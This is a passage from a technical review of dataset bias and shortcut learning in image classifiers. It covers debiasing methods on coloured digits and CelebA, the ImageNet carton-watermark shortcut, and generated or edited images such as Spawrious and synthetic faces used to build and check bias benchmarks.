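Adding DiD mostly recovers accuracy that LfF had lost. On the mildest version, LfF with DiD does no better than ERM. On the version with one biased colour, it is five points better than ERM on conflicting digits, but accuracy on guiding digits falls from 99.3% to 83.0%, and average accuracy is slightly below ERM's. On both milder versions of Corrupted CIFAR10, it is still behind ERM on conflicting images by about a point or less. Someone who suspects only a mild bias would therefore lose little by using ERM.

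DiD also requires a transformation that removes the target feature but keeps the bias feature. For hair colour, Kuang and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale, which leaves gender visible. JTT's worst-group accuracy then rose from 73.1% to 81.6%, and its average accuracy from 80.5% to 86.9%. MultiCelebA would need a transformation that hides the cheekbones but not gender or age, and shuffling patches would probably obscure all three. Kuang and colleagues did not test DiD on any dataset with two known biases.

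The names of the milder versions may also mislead. Kuang and colleagues describe the mildest as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but by their own formula each of its colours has a magnitude of 0.37. That is much lower than the 3.2 of the usual design, but it is twice the magnitude for men in the hair-colour task, and at a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence would be 1. The experiment most clearly varies how often relying on the bias gives the right answer.

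### Extreme bias as a stress test

Kim and colleagues write that they made MultiCelebA's training data extremely biased to simulate challenging conditions, so its proportions are not meant to match those of ordinary photographs. De Moura Matos and colleagues describe building a strong correlation into the training set as common practice in this research.

On the mildest coloured digits, ERM already classifies 91% of the conflicting images correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. A more severe test leaves more room and also shows which methods fail when conflicting examples are very scarce, as they can be in practice.

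But LfF improves on ordinary training under severe bias and does great harm under mild bias, so passing a stress test does not guarantee that a method will work in milder conditions. A good score on an extreme benchmark is therefore evidence that a method can resist strong bias, but only weak evidence that it is safe to use on a collection whose bias nobody has measured.

However, mild bias by this measure does not always lead to such failures. Kim and colleagues report the following results for the hair-colour task, where the magnitude is at most 0.18.

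| Method | Worst-group accuracy | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.8 | 94.9 |
| LfF | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| JTT | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| EIIL | 81.7 | 85.7 |

All three debiasing methods infer the bias without labels. On a real collection with its original proportions, they greatly improve performance on the worst group but lose 7 to 9 points in distribution. Ordinary training does very badly on the worst group, so a bias with a low magnitude can still be harmful. Magnitude does not account for how easily a network can detect the attribute or how few examples the rarest combination has.

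Low prevalence is not the only cause of failure, since most methods in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* did harm on UrbanCars, where prevalence is 1.

The results are also weak evidence about methods that use bias labels. Upweighting should be fairly safe under mild bias, because when the groups are close to the same size, its weights are nearly equal and it differs little from ordinary training. Kuang and colleagues did not test this. The most informative test for MultiCelebA would be to train the same methods on several selections of CelebA photographs, ranging from CelebA's original proportions to MultiCelebA's, and see where each method starts to help.

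### A watermark in ImageNet

A bias can matter even if it appears in only a tiny share of a collection's images. In the paper that introduced UrbanCars, Li and colleagues also describe a shortcut they found in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare image networks. Many of the training pictures of cartons, or cardboard boxes, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. Maps of the regions that most influence a ResNet-50 show that it uses the watermark to recognise a carton.

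None of the carton pictures in the validation set has such a watermark. The network is 48% accurate on these pictures, compared with 76% over all classes. A low score in one class would not normally attract attention, and the standard test could not reveal the cause.

Li and colleagues therefore made a new test set, ImageNet-W. They overlaid a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, on the centre of every validation picture. They compared each model's accuracy with and without it, measuring the change over all classes and the *carton gap*, which is the change on pictures of cartons, where a model that relies on the watermark should improve.

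| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change over all classes | Carton gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, trained against texture | 60.1 | −17.3 | +52 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5 | −14.8 | +22 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |

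A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine. MAE, SWAG and CLIP are ways of training such networks. MAE uses only ImageNet pictures, and SWAG starts with 3.6 billion other pictures.

ResNet-50's accuracy falls to 49.4%. Larger models lose much less, but every model in the comparison loses accuracy overall and gets better at recognising cartons. MAE loses only 3.5 points over all classes, yet its accuracy on cartons rises by 30 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that rise amounts to 15 pictures, and differences of a few points between models' carton gains mean little.

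The second row suggests a Whac-A-Mole effect in a real collection. That network was trained on pictures redrawn in other styles, which makes texture a less reliable cue to the class, and its carton gap is 12 points larger than the ordinary ResNet-50's. CutMix, which tripled the background gap on UrbanCars, nearly halved the carton gap here. A method's side effects on one pair of biases may therefore be a poor predictor of its effects on another.

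Not all of the 26.7 points come from the carton shortcut. The watermark raises the average probability that ResNet-50 assigns to "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points. A central overlay also hides part of the object and can point to other classes. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and examined 20 networks. Chinese characters also affected the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and in GoogLeNet, an older network, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes responded to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mainly on classes where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Because the effect varied with the type of character, the networks must react to more than the obstruction.

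Cartons are one class in a thousand, so watermarked cartons can make up at most about 0.1% of the training pictures. Kuang and colleagues would call this a bias with high magnitude and very low prevalence, similar to their version of the digits with one biased colour. It would barely show up in a summary of the whole dataset or in a test set drawn in the same way as the validation pictures.

The correlation also extends beyond ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. Two of those versions, neither trained on ImageNet's labels, had carton gaps of 12 and 16 points. More data from the same source will repeat the association.

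Fine-tuned networks can inherit sensitivity to watermarks, but it may be possible to remove some of it. Bykov and colleagues took the features of a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer for Caltech-256, another set of object photographs. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese watermarks greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

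Researchers still use the test in 2026. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) changed how a vision transformer combines its patches. Ordinary attention gives even irrelevant patches a positive weight. Their version computes a second set of weights that favours the least relevant patches, subtracts it from the first and sets negative results to almost zero. They trained the networks from scratch on ImageNet, including its watermarked cartons, and report that the loss of accuracy and the carton gap both shrank.

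*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W by using class names as watermarks. DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone, lost no accuracy on these images. CLIP and SigLIP did, and their training on pictures with captions may have taught them to read the words. These results therefore don't show whether CLIP and SigLIP associate the original watermark with cartons, or whether DINOv2 would ignore it.

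## Generated and edited images as a middle course

A designer can paste a car onto a new background but can't change the age or gender of a face by cutting and pasting. Image generators may offer a way around this, because the designer can describe a picture in words, or steer the generator towards an older face or longer hair, and get an image that looks like a photograph. The designer can then produce as many images of rare attribute combinations as of common ones. However, generators learn from collected pictures, so they may reproduce correlations that the designer did not ask for.

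### Dogs on chosen backgrounds

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. A script filled in a sentence with a breed, a location, a time of day and sometimes a fur colour and a pose, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated a picture from it. Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog, so a second model captioned each picture, and the designers kept only pictures whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". The word "dog" confirms that a dog is present, but not its breed.

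The target is the breed, and the only deliberate bias attribute is the background, so the groups GG to CC do not apply here. Spawrious instead varies how classes pair up with backgrounds. In a *one-to-one* correlation, each breed has its own usual background. In a *many-to-many* correlation, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share two others. Both come in three levels of difficulty. The hard versions look like this:

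| Breed | One-to-one: usual in training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle | mountain | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain | snow | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow | desert | desert, mountain | beach, snow |
| Corgi | desert | jungle | desert, mountain | beach, snow |

In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its usual background in 97% of its pictures in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The rest show a beach, which is equally common for all four breeds and so does not indicate the breed. No training picture shows a dog on another breed's usual background.

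The many-to-many version has no exceptions. The background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the classifier has to look at the dog to choose between them. A classifier that did this could label every training picture correctly and still get every test picture wrong.

Alavi reports worst-group accuracy on the hard versions, with a group for each combination of breed and location:

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
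|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| JTT | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| DFR | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| PEEL with generated edits | 73.2 | 46.5 |

GroupDRO gains 25 points over ERM on the one-to-one version but only 6 on the many-to-many version, probably because the one-to-one version includes beach pictures that GroupDRO can give more weight. In the many-to-many version, every training picture supports the shortcut, so no weighting can discourage it.

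The 2023 scores are averages over the test set and not comparable with these. Lynch and colleagues got 71.3% and 58.7% with ERM, and 77.0% and 60.9% with GroupDRO. Alavi's GroupDRO model averaged 89.3% on the one-to-one version, 12 points more than theirs. Lynch and colleagues appear to have used the two halves of the training data as GroupDRO's groups, which would not have separated the beach pictures from the others.

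Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by ERM's performance and offer no theoretical reason for the differences. A low score on a hard version could therefore partly reflect dogs that are difficult to tell apart on certain backgrounds. The training and test pictures also come from the same generator. If Stable Diffusion renders corgis in a peculiar way, a classifier can learn that peculiarity in training and use it on the test without lowering its score.

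### Faces that differ in one attribute

Generated faces allow a similar experiment on people. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) re-examined a finding that gender classifiers make the most mistakes on dark-skinned women. The finding came from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa. Hardly any light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so a classifier that relies on hair length could seem biased by skin colour.

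The researchers used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a face. Human raters scored 5,000 random faces for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length. For each attribute $k$, a linear model then found the direction $n_k$ in which changing the numbers changes that attribute most. To change attribute $j$ alone, the researchers moved along an adjusted direction $v_j$:

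$$z' = z + c\,v_j, \qquad v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \ \text{ for every } k \neq j,$$

where $c$ is the size of the change. Without the adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

Researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of each face, and their ratings served as the correct answers instead of the generator's settings. After the researchers removed children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, 5,335 of the 8,000 faces remained.

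Two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, another face collection, did worst on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, as in the earlier study. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered. The portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the results on generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

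However, the generator had correlations of its own. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not increase errors on men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. Earrings could help a classifier recognize dark-skinned women, so the true effect of skin colour may be larger than the experiment measured. The raters had not scored earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them.

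Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the approach to systems that judge whether two pictures show the same person. They made six versions of each of 100 generated faces, one for each combination of two genders and three races. They changed pose, lighting, age or expression, one at a time, which produced 10,200 faces in total. Because the faces don't belong to real people, nine raters judged whether each pair looked like the same person, and their consensus was used as the correct answer.

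Three recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones, but Liang and colleagues did not run the same comparison on photographs. They also used an automatic classifier to label the faces from which they learned the race and gender directions. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this because a classifier's own biases can affect the edits. However, the raters' scores followed the intended changes in all six groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

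In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared a larger version of this set with photographs. They measured how closely CLIP associates each face with words for traits such as warmth and competence. On the generated faces, the six groups were clearly distinct, and the association of Black women with competence fell steeply with age. On photographs from FairFace and UTKFace, the groups overlapped and this decline was not evident.

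Hausladen and colleagues argue that uncontrolled expression, lighting and pose hide such patterns in photographs. Their measurements support this, since smiling changed CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. But the generated set repeats the same 100 starting faces in every group, which would also make its groups look more distinct than those in a varied collection.

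The parliamentary portraits showed an effect of skin colour that nearly vanished on generated faces, but the photographs in the CLIP comparison showed a smaller effect than the generated faces did. Uncontrolled attributes in photographs may therefore create an apparent bias in one collection and hide a real one in another.

### How often an automatic edit works

A designer can also edit real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face and keeps the rest of the scene, partly because fully generated pictures may contain artefacts specific to the generator. This approach still depends on the edit changing the face as intended.

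Alavi tested image edits for training data. One program outlined the part of a picture to change, a generator repainted it, and a vision-language model checked the result. At most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object the classifier was meant to recognize, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other.

A failed edit of this kind leaves the shortcut in place, though it does not give the classifier a wrong label. Suppose a background matches the class in 95% of the training pictures, and an editor tries to switch it in all of them. If 14% of the attempts succeed, the background still matches in 82%, and its salience in the linear model falls only from 2.94 to 1.54. If 43% succeed, the background matches in 56%, and its salience falls to 0.25.

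The next table gives Alavi's worst-group accuracy with generated edits and, where the images consist of separate layers, with exact ones.

| Dataset | ERM | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds with a watermark | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |
| CelebA hair colour | 44.8 | 42.8 | – |

Generated edits help on all three composited datasets, but they help much less than exact edits on the two bird datasets. On CelebA they do not beat ERM. The CelebA result is weak evidence on whether training on edited faces helps, because two of the three runs kept no edits. In the third, the checks removed the edit that changed gender directly and left only a beard edit and an irrelevant one. Alavi also retrained only the last layer on 20,000 photographs, which gave 43.5% without any edits. The runs failed to produce usable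 gender edits, and BiasEdit's gains on smiling faces show that edited faces can help.

Image-editing models may fail most often on the combinations of attributes that a benchmark needs most. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model trained on CelebA that suppressed the change when the researchers tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in that dataset. When they changed the apparent gender of a face, the model kept the hair length but removed make-up, which is strongly correlated with gender in CelebA. A benchmark designer could not use such an edit to vary gender and make-up separately.

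### Generated pictures for validation

Generated pictures can also replace the balanced, hand-labelled validation set that DFR needs. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) sorted the training pictures of each class into clusters of similar images, without using bias labels. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce pictures from a given cluster, and generated the same number for each. They used these pictures for DFR and tested the network on the benchmark's own test images.

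| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| DFR, hand-labelled validation pictures | 89.7 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| DFR, generated validation pictures | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

The generated pictures did better than hand-labelled ones on CelebA and MetaShift, but slightly worse on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues suggest that real groups contain many subtypes, and that the clusters balance these more finely than labels for hair colour and gender do. In Waterbirds, the labelled groups already match the artificial bias.

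They also acknowledge that the hand-labelled comparison was weak. They balanced the CelebA validation set by cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 728 photographs, and did this only once. Standard DFR repeats the random selection and adds a penalty that limits how many features the last layer uses. It reaches 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 82.6% for generated pictures. The table also shows only the best generated result from three set sizes. On MetaShift, the smallest generated set gave 62.6%, which is below ERM.

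Even so, 82.6% is 38 points above ERM, and the method needed no bias labels. The generator's faults are also less likely to distort this score than a score on Spawrious, because the test pictures did not come from the generator. Peculiarities in the generated pictures would more likely lower the score than raise it.

The choice of what to generate also affects accuracy. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues doubled the training set with generated pictures and did not refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy fell by 2.7 points on Waterbirds and barely changed on CelebA when the instructions named only the class, but rose by 4.3 and 5.2 points, respectively, when the instructions favoured rare clusters. These figures come from a single run, and none of the experiments measured two biases separately.

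### Checks for a generated benchmark

A generated benchmark should come with evidence that each picture still matches its target label. Automatic checks can miss obvious damage. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network that proposed edits painted over the object itself, and 79% to 92% of those edits passed the CLIP check.

People can check a sample of the edits, but it has to be large enough. If someone checks 50 edits and finds none that changed the target, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. On the watermarked birds, the estimated tolerance was 3% with one bias still in place. Ruling out a rate above 3% at the same confidence would take 99 error-free edits.

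The designers also need to check the picture itself, not just the instruction, to confirm that the bias attribute changed. Otherwise guiding pictures end up in the conflicting groups and make a biased classifier look better than it is. If only 43% of the test pictures labeled as conflicting had the new background, a classifier that relied entirely on the background would score 57% on them instead of zero.

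The hardest thing to establish is that the generator added no correlations of its own. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audits eight text-to-image models and reports that the emotion named in a prompt affects the demographics of the faces. A designer who asked only for smiling and frowning people could create an age or gender bias by accident. Training a generator only on smiling faces does not solve this, because the generator also copies whatever else is common among people who smile, so *DoubleGen* (2025) corrects for up to 31 other attributes in CelebA. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative edits, and human raters confirmed that the team's simpler changes did not alter the apparent gender.

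Extra pictures from the same generator can serve as a control. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested whether certain classifiers assume that objects have their typical attributes, such as their usual colour. The generator might have caused the apparent effect by making one object larger or more conspicuous, so the study also tested pictures of objects in unnatural colours, generated the same way. The effect disappeared, although any such layout flaw should have remained.

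For faces, the designers can have people rate many attributes besides the intended ones and compare the ratings across groups, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did. Their experience with earrings shows that someone also has to look through the pictures for attributes that were not rated.
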